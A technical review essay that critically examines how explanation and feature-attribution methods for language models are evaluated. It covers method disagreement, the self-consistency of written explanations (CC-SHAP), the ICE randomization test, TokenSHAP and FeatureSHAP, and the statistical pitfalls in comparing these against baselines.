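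Differences between models can be much larger than the effect of paraphrasing. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), paraphrasing SST-2 test reviews lowered a stability score for SHAP explanations from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa. DistilBERT scored 0.006 before paraphrasing. For large language models, the wording of the instructions also matters, and the ICE study too found sensitivity to prompts.

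### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this topic in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top-k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The last two measures compare how the methods rank a set of features that the user selects, using Spearman's correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order.

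For an LSTM that classified news by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is extremely strict because it counts only words that have the same rank in both lists, though these low values are often quoted as severe disagreement. If one method ranks an extra word first and otherwise gives the same order as another, the two share 10 of their top 11 words but have a rank agreement of zero. In the same experiment, feature agreement between the gradient and input×gradient was 0.61, against about 0.25 for words chosen at random from a text of average length.

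Agreement between methods also depends on the size of the units they score. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Comparing scores for sentences instead of tokens might similarly raise agreement on text.

In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, participants either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

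The choice of k affects agreement too. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, measure it as follows, where r(w) is the share of methods that put token w in their top k:

agreement@k = Σ_w r(w) / (number of tokens with r(w) > 0)

When two methods share c of their k tokens, this equals k/(2k − c). The score is 0.5 even when they share no tokens, so 0.6 indicates much less overlap than it seems to. Larger values of k also raise agreement by chance. In a sentence of 21 tokens, two random selections of 4 would score about 0.55, and two random selections of 10 about 0.66. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) likewise warns that too high a k inflates agreement, while too low a k excludes important tokens.

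Their solution is to set k separately for each attribution, by counting the tokens that score above the sentence's average and above both their neighbours. On e-SNLI, this selected 4.5 tokens on average for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while people highlighted about 4. Agreement improved mainly for integrated gradients and input×gradient. For input×gradient, the gain was 0.10 over a fixed k of 1 but only 0.02 over a k of 4, with no gain over any k above 5. Part of the improvement may come from selecting more tokens.

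### Whether methods ought to agree

Some researchers have tested new attribution methods by whether they agree with established ones. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) trace this practice to Jain and Wallace (2019), who rejected attention as an explanation partly because it correlated weakly with gradients and leave-one-out. To see whether established methods agree with each other, Neely and colleagues compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP on five datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, the share of token pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. With closely related methods left out, the correlation averaged 0.43 for an LSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT.

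Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings can be equally faithful, so more than one of these methods could be good for DistilBERT even though their rankings disagree. For example, when two words together create a contradiction, either could reasonably rank first. Methods can also measure different things about the same model, as the earlier examples of removal and gradients showed.

That defence doesn't apply to methods with the same target. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their correlation on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18. If they use the same reference input, at least one of them must be inaccurate. Each agreed much better with the algorithm it is built on, so similar computation evidently produced more agreement than a shared target did. Grad-SHAP's correlation with integrated gradients was 0.39 to 0.55, and Deep-SHAP's correlation with DeepLIFT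 was 0.45 to 0.60.

Neely and colleagues originally recommended diagnostic tests instead of agreement. A longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), recommends having people check whether explanations match human intuition. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this would test plausibility, so the earlier advice is better for evaluating faithfulness.

High agreement can also have causes other than accuracy. *CALM* (2026), which presents a language model for cultural tasks, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.67 between SHAP and LIME scores on 1,000 texts as evidence of robust consistency. But both methods alter the text and measure how the output changes, so the resulting broken sentences can affect both sets of scores in the same way. Researchers can also train a model to increase agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes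 a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement during training. Such training might make the model closer to linear, and many methods give the same answer on linear models. Agreement would then rise because the model had changed, without any improvement in the methods.

### Written explanations and self-consistency

A chat model can also explain its answer in words. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of whether such explanations are faithful measure self-consistency instead. The tests edit the input or the model's reasoning and check whether its answers and explanations are still consistent. For example, one test inserts a word that changes the answer, and counts the explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention that word. None of the tests examines how the model computes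 the answer or the explanation. A model could use separate parameters for each and still be consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

The argument is strongest for faithfulness to a model's internal workings. If faithfulness instead concerns the model's behaviour, an edit that changes the answer is direct evidence of what the answer depends on. An explanation that leaves out the edited word is at least incomplete, so failing such a test is informative even if passing it proves little.

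When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples each, the results conflicted. For Llama-2-7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. The range is wide partly because some tests judged explanations written after the answer and others judged reasoning written before it, but the five tests of reasoning alone still ranged from 1% to 58%. GPT-2's answers hardly reacted to edits, so it scored 100% on tests that required a stable answer and 0% on tests that required a change.

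Their own measure, CC-SHAP, works in four steps:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token for the answer.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all absolute values, which gives rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each input token.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two lists.

Suppose that a chat model, like the earlier classifier, relies on "festival" when it judges "A superb festival film". In this invented example, the answer's ratios for "superb", "festival" and "film" are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The model's explanation is "superb acting", with ratios of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for its first word and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for its second. Comparing their averages (0.7, 0.1 and 0.2) with the answer's ratios gives a CC-SHAP of 0.28. This low score correctly suggests that the explanation draws on different evidence from the answer.

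CC-SHAP values were mostly close to zero. On e-SNLI, with explanations written after the answer, they were −0.11 for Llama-2-7B and 0.13 for its chat version, and −0.08 for Mistral-7B and 0.18 for its chat version. The chat versions were usually more self-consistent, but the Falcon models did not follow this pattern. Model size had no clear effect.

A faithful explanation probably does not need attributions similar to those for the model's answer, although Parcalabescu and Frank assume that it does. Writing "I chose positive because of the word festival" requires the model to build a sentence and refer back to its answer, so it may draw on parts of the prompt that did not affect the label. Sampling error is also a concern with CC-SHAP. It uses 2p + 1 random subsets for p tokens, or 201 for a prompt of 100 tokens, and Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP was very unstable with a similar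 number. Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP varied little over three runs, but averaging over 100 examples can hide large errors in individual explanations.

### The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, which makes large studies impractical. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* therefore replaces Shapley values with LIME and with layer integrated gradients (LIG), a version of integrated gradients. Admoni, Amir and colleagues used both methods to build the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, published in 2026, which covers about 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama-3 models on four multiple-choice datasets. The model wrote five explanations for each answer, and the researchers compared the attribution for the answer's log-probability with that for each explanation's log-probability.

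They prefer Spearman's correlation to cosine similarity because it separates the five explanations more clearly. For Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average LIME score ranged from 0.05 for the worst explanation to 0.32 for the best with Spearman's correlation, but only from 0.08 to 0.09 with cosine similarity.

A wide range helps in choosing between explanations only if it reflects real differences, and noise can also produce a wide range. Spearman correlations between unrelated rankings of n tokens have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.11 for a prompt of 77 tokens. The best and worst of five such correlations would differ by 0.27 on average, the same gap as in the LIME results. LIME used only 500 random perturbations per attribution. LIG, which doesn't sample, had a higher average correlation (0.42 against LIME's 0.18) and a smaller gap (0.15). Sampling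 error in the LIME scores could explain this pattern, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to explain themselves more consistently. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. Of the five explanations, the preferred one had the highest Spearman correlation and the rejected one had the lowest. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the trained model wrote both the answers and the explanations. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

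| Dataset and attribution method | Worst of five, before | Worst of five, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, LIME | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.182 | 0.206 |
| ECQA, LIG | 0.347 | 0.366 | 0.425 | 0.437 |
| ARC-Easy, LIME | −0.019 | 0.018 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| ARC-Easy, LIG | 0.374 | 0.399 | 0.456 | 0.471 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. The score gains are real but small, and reporting them as percentages makes them look larger. The paper describes the change from −0.019 to 0.018 as a 92.6% improvement that nearly doubles the score, but a percentage increase from a negative number has no clear meaning. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred explanations lowered the mean on ECQA from 0.182 to 0.107, so the rejected examples were essential.

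The improvements carried over to other datasets but not to other attribution methods. After training with LIG on ECQA, Llama-3.1-8B's mean score measured with LIME was still 0.177. Admoni and colleagues argue that training did not exploit quirks of a method, because cosine similarity also improved, though they optimized only Spearman's correlation. But both measures compare the same attributions, so a quirk of LIME could raise both, which makes the lack of transfer between methods the more relevant evidence.

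LIME and LIG chose the same explanation as most consistent about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Random choices among five candidates would give the same rates, though *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* calls the agreement moderate. Self-consistency was nearly the same for right and wrong answers (0.186 and 0.182 for Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA with LIME), so it cannot be used to detect mistakes.

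### From consistency to quality

An attribution that scores tokens only by position is useless, but it would have a Spearman correlation of 1 across repeat runs, across seeds and between a model's answer and its explanation. Attention benefited similarly in Mersha and colleagues' results. It scored 0.9999 on their consistency measure for every model and dataset, which is unsurprising because the measure compares attributions with attention weights. But for BERT-base on film reviews, attention had the lowest score of five methods for distinguishing between classes, at 0.12 against 0.58 to 0.72 for the others.

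Attention also ranked first on their robustness measure, the average absolute change in a word's score after a small edit. This measure depends on the scale of the scores. Attention weights that add up to 1 over 200 tokens average 0.005, so their average change must be small, and dividing any method's scores by 100 would make that method look 100 times more robust. A rank correlation or cosine similarity would avoid this problem.

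Low consistency between repeat runs on an unchanged model and text always indicates error, because the model's behaviour is the same in every run. When the model or the text has changed, a researcher can check whether the change in attributions is justified by testing each attribution on the other model or text. Suppose that one retrained classifier relies on "superb" and another on "wonderful". Removing the word that each attribution ranks first might lower its own model's output by 0.5 and leave the other model's output unchanged, in which case the attributions differ because the models do. If each attribution did equally well on both models, the difference would more likely be noise, or a choice between words that matter equally to both.

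## Comparing explanation methods with baselines

A faithfulness score means little without a baseline. If removing an attribution's two highest-scoring words lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.50, but removing two random words lowers it by 0.45 on average, the attribution is only slightly better than random selection. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty report similar cases for the steps of models' written reasoning. With Llama-70B on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was close to the maximum, at 0.95, because removing almost anything damaged the answer, but the win rate against random selections was only 19%.

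### What each comparison controls for

Different comparison baselines rule out different explanations for a good score:

| Comparison baseline | What it controls for | What a win over it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, equal in number | The amount of text removed and the general damage done by removal | The method may simply prefer content words |
| Rules based on position or word frequency | Habits that need no access to the model | The method may find what matters for the task, not for the model |
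| Leave-one-out | Whether a more complex method is worth its extra cost | Both may miss redundant words |
| Human rationales | What a reader could guess without seeing the model | The model may not use the evidence that people use |
| Established attribution methods | Whether the new method improves on those available | All of them may be poor |

Random tokens are the easiest of these baselines to beat. "The plot drags but the acting is superb" has four content words ("plot", "drags", "acting" and "superb") and four function words. A random pair of words includes "superb" 25% of the time, while a random pair of content words includes it 50% of the time. The rarest words are usually content words, so a rule that picks them would often beat random tokens without using the model.

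Simple rules can also outperform sophisticated methods, as string matching did in the biography experiment by Rezaee and colleagues. Human rationales can be hard to outperform too, as Fayyaz and colleagues found with the fine-tuned models they tested.

Comparing methods with random scores can also reveal problems with the measure. Cohen and colleagues found that common removal tests for image classifiers often failed to separate real attribution maps from random ones. Tests that delete pixels failed in this way for all four models they tested, and tests that replace pixels with average colours failed for all three convolutional networks. When several established methods all score about the same as random, the test may be flawed. But a measure that does separate real maps from random ones could still be measuring the wrong thing, such as how well a map follows the outline of an object.

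### The ICE randomization test

*ICE*, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, makes the comparison with random tokens part of the score. The test keeps the rationale R, removes or replaces all the other tokens, and computes normalized score retention (NSR):

NSR(R) = [ s(R kept) − s(empty) ] / [ s(x) − s(empty) ]

Here s is the model's score for its original prediction, and s(empty) is the score when the prompt contains the instructions but no text. An NSR of 1 means the rationale preserves the whole effect of the text, and 0 means it preserves none.

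Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty text and 0.72 for the rationale alone ("gorgeous" and "seductive"). NSR is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. They then draw 50 random sets of two tokens and compute NSR for each. If the rationale has a higher NSR than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

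Their second removal operator, retrieval infill, replaces the other words with tokens from unrelated texts, after filtering out tokens that suggest a label. In the example, this lowers the score of the same rationale to 0.61, its NSR to 0.39 and its win rate to 68%. They call this result "weakly faithful", although anything above 60% is faithful on their own scale.

The example is too short to show how the test works on longer texts. Five words form only ten pairs, one of which is the rationale itself. Unless the sampling excludes that pair, a random draw will pick it one time in ten. Ties do not count as wins, so even the best possible pair would then have an expected win rate of only 90%.

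Normalization usually doesn't affect the win rate, because the rationale and the random sets share the same s(x) and s(empty). But it reverses the comparison when the full text makes the predicted label less likely than an empty text does. For example, if s(x) is 0.55 and s(empty) is 0.60, a rationale that retains a score of 0.50 has an NSR of 2, while one that retains only 0.40 has an NSR of 4 and wins. Comparing the retained scores directly would avoid this reversal.

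A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. If the NSRs of random sets cluster tightly around 0.70, a rationale with an NSR of 0.73 could beat nearly all of them while preserving hardly any more of the prediction. Reporting the average difference in NSR along with the win rate would show how small these wins are.

### Results for seven language models

The main experiment covers seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, with 500 examples from each dataset. The task in AG News is to sort news articles by topic. The rationale is the top 20% of tokens, ranked either by gradient or by attention averaged over all layers and heads. The table shows win rates in percent with deletion as the removal operator.

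| Model | SST-2, attention | SST-2, gradient | IMDb, attention | IMDb, gradient | e-SNLI, attention | e-SNLI, gradient | AG News, attention | AG News, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 42.6 | 64.0 | 29.5 | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 66.6 | 45.3 | 57.0 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 56.0 | 44.2 |
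| Llama-3.1 | 53.2 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 47.4 | 85.2 | 97.2 | 47.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 68.4 | 55.4 | 94.9 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 | 55.1 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 47.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 71.1 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 63.7 | 55.2 | 49.4 | 39.1 |

Attention beat the gradient in 25 of the 28 pairs. On AG News it did so for six of the seven models, so it is odd that the paper's practical guidelines recommend the gradient for topic classification.

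Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate of 55% as the threshold for positive evidence, and changing the removal operator moved attention across it in 5 of 28 settings. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill. The gradient's win rate stayed at about 83%, so changing the operator also reversed the ranking of the two methods.

That 44-point gap is exceptional. In the paper's full results for attention, the median gap is about 3 points, and only four gaps exceed 10. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but infill usually did on IMDb reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little normal text.

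Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating agreement as strong evidence. To support this, they examine cases with supposedly known outcomes. In four film reviews, the gradient picked an unimportant word, usually "a", and had a win rate of 0% with both operators. But their examples of "genuinely faithful" attributions have no independent confirmation. They chose two settings in which both operators gave high win rates, which is the sign they wanted to validate. Planted shortcuts would be a better check.

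### Sensitivity to rationale size and prompt

The size of the rationale, k, can change which attribution method looks better. For GPT-2 on German texts, the gradient had a higher win rate than attention when the rationale was 10% of the tokens (54.5% against 47.2%), but a much lower one when it was 50% (42.0% against 66.6%).

Prompt wording had a similar effect. Across five prompts for SST-2, attention's win rate on GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. It was 10.7 points higher than the gradient's with the standard prompt and 11.8 points lower with a minimal one. On e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. GPT-2's accuracy on that task was only 31% to 34%, about chance level for three labels, so the methods were explaining predictions that had little to do with the correct answer.

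The paper also reports different win rates for some settings in different sections. For GPT-2 with attention on French texts, the win rate is 15.8% in the main comparison of languages, one of the most extreme results in the study, but 49.0% in the test of rationale sizes with the same 20% of tokens. Something else must have changed between the two runs, and until someone identifies it, the lower figure is weak evidence that attention misleads users in French.

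### The correlation with human rationales

The correlations between win rate and overlap with human highlights are all below 0.04 in absolute value, but with 351 to 493 e-SNLI examples per comparison, each estimate is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. DeepSeek's attention had the highest correlation (0.033), with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.13. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they cannot rule out small correlations.

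Using only 50 random sets adds some noise to each win rate, but not enough to hide a strong relationship. If true win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this noise would lower a correlation by about 2%. The other choices in the test matter more, particularly the fixed 20% cut-off and the use of deletion.

### How many explanations were worse than random

*ICE* reports that nearly a third of the explanations tested with deletion on English texts were "anti-faithful", or worse than random. This matches the table above, where 18 of the 56 win rates are below 50%. But nine of those 18 are between 45% and 50%, and only two are below 40%, the level that the paper's figure marks as strongly anti-faithful. Those two are the gradient's results for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and for DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%). This breakdown is not in the paper and comes from counting its published win rates.

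The paper's scale is also asymmetric around 50%. For LFM2, a win rate of 50.3% counts as near-random, but 49.6% counts as anti-faithful. The five reported confidence intervals extend about 2 to 6 points on either side of the win rate. If all 18 settings had intervals as wide as the widest of these, nine of the intervals would include 50%.

Ties also lower the expected win rate for random scores. If a share t of comparisons end in ties, that rate is (1 − t)/2 instead of 50%, so 10% ties would lower it to 45%. The effect could be much larger for GPT-2 on SST-2 when the researchers replaced tokens with masks. Attention's win rate there was about 13%, which they attribute to degenerate outputs. If those outputs made three quarters of the comparisons tie, random scores would also have a win rate of about 13%. Ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gradient's win rate was 22%.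 Counting each tie as half a win would bring the expected rate for random scores back to 50%.

In 18 settings, about a third of the total, the attribution did no better than random tokens at preserving the prediction. Fourteen of these involved the gradient. The other four involved attention and also stayed below 50% with infill, so deletion alone cannot explain these four failures.

### When a reported zero does not mean zero

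For BERT classifiers, Basu and Chakraborty also report the share of examples on which the rationale was significantly better than random. With M random sets, they calculate

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (M + 1)

They used 100 random sets, so even a rationale that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.0099. They then corrected for testing many examples at once with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives, here to 10%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i for which

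p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.10 × i / 500

Every example up to that rank counts as significant. No p-value can be smaller than 0.0099, so the condition cannot hold until i reaches 50. The reported share is therefore 0% if 49 of the 500 rationales beat all 100 of their random sets, even though only about five would do so by chance. If 50 do, the share is 10%.

The paper does not discuss this limit, which follows from its formula and settings if the correction covers each dataset separately. Its results are consistent with the limit, since none of the reported shares lies between 0% and 10%. On SST-2, the shares were 11.4% for LIME and 0% for integrated gradients, attention and the gradient. On IMDb, they were 57.4% for the gradient, 33.2% for attention and 0% for LIME and integrated gradients. LIME's 11.4% on SST-2 represents 57 examples, and with eight fewer it would also have become 0%. The difference between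 LIME and integrated gradients on SST-2 could therefore be as small as 57 examples against 49.

Using 4,999 random sets would lower the smallest p-value to 0.0002, enough for a single example to count as significant, but would take 50 times as much computation. It also would not help with very short texts, because a ten-token sentence has only 45 possible pairs and more draws would just repeat them. It takes less computation to test whether the average win rate over all 500 examples exceeds the rate for random scores.

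### How TokenSHAP assigns scores

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, estimate the importance of prompt tokens from a model's written responses alone. The method has five steps:

1. Generate a response to the full prompt.
2. Generate a response to every version of the prompt that lacks exactly one token.
3. Do the same for a random sample of other token subsets. The sampling ratio determines how many.
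4. Measure how similar each response is to the original, using the cosine similarity of their weighted word counts.
5. Score each token by the average similarity of responses to prompts that include it, minus the average for prompts that do not, and then normalize the scores.

The last step takes a plain difference of averages, which gives all subsets equal weight, so it does not calculate a Shapley value even if the sample includes every possible subset. A Shapley value weights subsets by their size, as Naudot and colleagues do in llmSHAP. If the model reproduces its response only when all three words of a prompt are present, and otherwise writes something completely different, each word's Shapley value is 1/3, but the difference of averages is 1/4. With four or more tokens, the two formulas can rank tokens differently.

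Sampling creates a larger problem, because the versions with one missing token are always included. Any given token is present in all but one of these nearly complete prompts, which raises its score whether or not it matters. Take a prompt of ten tokens and a sample of 20 further subsets, half of which contain a token that has no effect. Suppose that removing this token leaves the response unchanged (similarity 1), removing any other single token gives a similarity of 0.9, and the random subsets average 0.4. The irrelevant token then scores

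(9 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4)/19 − (1 + 10 × 0.4)/11 = 0.64 − 0.45 = 0.18

before normalization, although its Shapley value is zero. The other tokens get a similar boost, so their order may not change much, but the contrast between important and irrelevant tokens shrinks.

If there are no extra random subsets, TokenSHAP ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. With bᵢ for the similarity after removing token i, and B for the sum of these similarities over all n tokens, the score is

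φᵢ = (B − bᵢ)/(n − 1) − bᵢ

This falls steadily as bᵢ rises, so the token whose removal changes the response most always ranks first. The published pseudocode covers only this case, because it sets the total number of subsets to the smaller of n and the number implied by the sampling ratio, and so never samples extra subsets. "The smaller of" is probably a misprint for "the larger of", since the text describes additional sampling.

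Horovicz and Goldshmidt also compared estimates at different sampling ratios with the scores from all subsets. Adding a few random subsets to the leave-one-out versions could introduce noise without much gain in accuracy, and clear improvement began at a ratio of 0.4. For a prompt of 20 tokens, that ratio requires about 420,000 responses. Leave-one-out needs only 20, and for a prompt this long it might do just as well as sampling at any practical ratio. *The Query Channel* (2026) makes the related argument that splitting a text too finely creates more subsets than TokenSHAP can explore with a fixed number of queries.

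Naudot and colleagues describe a compromise that applies the Shapley formula within a small window that slides along the prompt, leaving everything outside it in place. A window of one token gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the full Shapley calculation. Comparing several window sizes would show how much the additional responses improve the scores. The compromise loses some of the Shapley value's guarantees, since the scores no longer add up to the total change and equivalent tokens can score differently.

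### What TokenSHAP's evaluation tested

In their abstract, Horovicz and Goldshmidt report "consistent improvements over existing baselines" in agreement with human judgments, faithfulness and consistency. Their only comparison with other methods uses prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. They inserted random words at random places in the prompts and subtracted the average score of the inserted words from that of the original words. A larger difference is supposed to be better.

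| Method | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |
| Llama 3, prompted to rate the tokens | 0.019 |
| Random scores | 0.017 |

Random scores don't depend on which words are new, so their difference should be close to zero. TokenSHAP's lead over them is 0.016, which is about how far their difference is from zero. If that deviation is noise, the lead could be noise too. The prompted model's lead of 0.002 is too small to be meaningful.

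Alternatively, the way the researchers pooled the words could have produced a positive difference for every method. If scores add up to 1 within each prompt, a word's average score is 0.10 in a ten-word prompt and 0.077 after three more words are inserted. The evaluation used both original and altered prompts. Pooling the original words from both versions would give them an average of 0.088, which is 0.012 above the inserted words, even if the scores were random. Comparing words only within the same altered prompt would remove this bias.

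The paper reports neither the number of prompts nor any standard errors, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right. Box plots show how widely the scores vary, but not how uncertain the averages are. Running the random baseline a few hundred times would have shown what differences occur by chance, and would have taken almost no compute because the baseline needs no responses from the model.

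Even a clear win would not support the abstract's claims. The study collected no human ratings or highlights, so it did not measure agreement with human judgments. It measured how closely sampled scores approach those from all subsets, but it did not compare this consistency with any other method's, and it did not include LIME, leave-one-out or any other established attribution method. The faithfulness test assumes that inserted words have no effect, but a random word in an instruction can easily change a model's response. When it does, a faithful method should give that word a high score.

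### Repairing the injection test

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) correct this last problem in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. Their method, FeatureSHAP, adapts TokenSHAP to score larger units, such as the parts of an instruction or the blocks of a program. To test it, they insert an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves, into a request for code and keep only the cases in which the model's output stays exactly the same. The models always choose the most probable token, which limits random variation. With three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and with GPT-4.1-nano, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence lower scores than random scoring or a prompted language model did.

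The filter makes the test much fairer, but it also gives leave-one-out a perfect result. Removing the inserted sentence restores the original prompt, which by construction produces the same output, so leave-one-out gives the sentence a score of exactly zero. Any comparison without leave-one-out therefore leaves out a simple baseline that no other method can beat on this test.

Shapley values don't have this guarantee. Suppose that a prompt consists of an instruction and the sentence about zebras. Removing the sentence doesn't change the output if the instruction is present, but given the sentence alone, the model writes something with a similarity of 0.2 to the original output. If the output for an empty prompt has a similarity of 0, the sentence's Shapley value is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1. This score is correct because Shapley values also take into account prompts without the instruction, but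 the test counts it as an error.

It is also unclear how much FeatureSHAP's success depended on the filter. Vitale and colleagues report setting the sampling ratio to 0, which in TokenSHAP leaves only the leave-one-out versions. No other unit could then score below the inserted one before normalization, so the method would have been almost certain to do well. But they also report limiting prompts to 12 units to compute exact Shapley values. If they used exact values, the result would be more informative.

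This kind of injection test also does not show whether a method can identify important text. A method that gave all its weight to the first unit would score very well unless the inserted sentence came first. Adding a second insertion that demonstrably changes the output, such as a new requirement for the code, would expose this flaw.

### Choosing rivals and matching rationales

A new attribution method should at least beat random scores. A stronger study also compares it with leave-one-out, a simple rule suited to the task, and at least one established method from each relevant family. The baselines should be tuned as carefully as the new method, because a single setting can change their results greatly, as the reference input did for integrated gradients in Bastings and colleagues' shortcut tests. If a researcher tunes a new method but leaves integrated gradients at its default setting,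 any advantage may come from the tuning. Researchers should therefore choose every method's settings on examples not used in the final comparison, with a similar number of trials for each, and report how many times each method runs the model.

The rationales being compared should also contain the same amount of text. Random scores beat several real methods on Soft-NS largely because they kept more words. For measures that use the score values directly, shuffling each method's scores among the tokens gives a random baseline with the same average and spread.

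A rationale and a random baseline with the same number of tokens are not always comparable. An attribution method might select a phrase such as "not very good", while three random tokens will usually be scattered, so the phrase could preserve the prediction better partly because it is readable. Shifting every position in the rationale by the same amount controls for this. For example, a rationale at positions 5, 6 and 12 could be compared with the tokens at positions 8, 9 and 15. For languages that a model splits into many small tokens, comparing whole words would also prevent a method from scoring better merely because it keeps words intact.

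A measure can favour methods that resemble it, as Rezaee and colleagues found when cosine similarity favoured methods based on shared wording. Repeating the comparison with a different removal operator or similarity score helps only if the second measure doesn't have the same bias. Planted cues can serve as a further check.

### Averages and uncertainty

An average over datasets can hide a method's failures. In the deletion results for Llama-3.1, the gradient's average win rate over the four datasets is 58.2%, which counts as weakly faithful on the ICE scale, but the rate is 97.2% on e-SNLI and below 50% on the other three. Averaging within a dataset can hide failures too, since an average of 50% could mean that every explanation is mediocre or that half are excellent and half are terrible. Reporting each dataset separately, along with the share of examples on which the method loses to random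 tokens, shows these failures.

Comparing two methods on the same texts requires the uncertainty of their difference, which separate error bars do not provide. Researchers can estimate it by calculating the difference in scores for each text, then the average and standard error of these differences. This accounts for the fact that some texts produce high scores for almost any method. Suppose two methods average 0.53 and 0.50 on 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 0.25 each. If the researcher treats the two sets of scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.035, and the lead of 0.03 could be noise. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.011 and the lead is convincing.

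Comparing many methods tends to inflate the best score, because the method that ranks first may owe part of its lead to chance. If eight methods are equally good and each average has an independent standard error of 0.02, the highest average will be about 0.03 too high on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by using one set of examples to pick the best method and another to estimate its lead. Random baselines and sampling methods such as LIME also need to be run with several seeds, because their scores vary between runs.

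### Matching the test to the claim

More data cannot help if a test measures a different property from the one researchers claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates faithfulness and plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, such as deciding when to rely on a model. Success on one of these properties does not support a claim about another.

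Surveys often blur the distinction between faithfulness and usefulness. Vitale and colleagues asked 37 people, recruited through their academic contacts, to judge whether FeatureSHAP's explanations were faithful and useful. Participants can say whether an explanation would help them, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, they cannot judge whether it is faithful. A better test of usefulness would count the errors people find in generated code with and without the explanations.

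Each of TokenSHAP's three claims would need a separate experiment. To test agreement with human judgment, researchers could have several people mark the important words in each prompt and compare TokenSHAP, leave-one-out and random scores with those markings. To test faithfulness, they could remove each method's top tokens from new prompts and measure the change in the probability of the original response, giving every method the same number of model runs. To test consistency, they could run each method repeatedly on the same prompts and measure how similar its rankings are. Leave-one-out would probably do well on this last test if the model always chose its most probable token, because it doesn't sample subsets at random.
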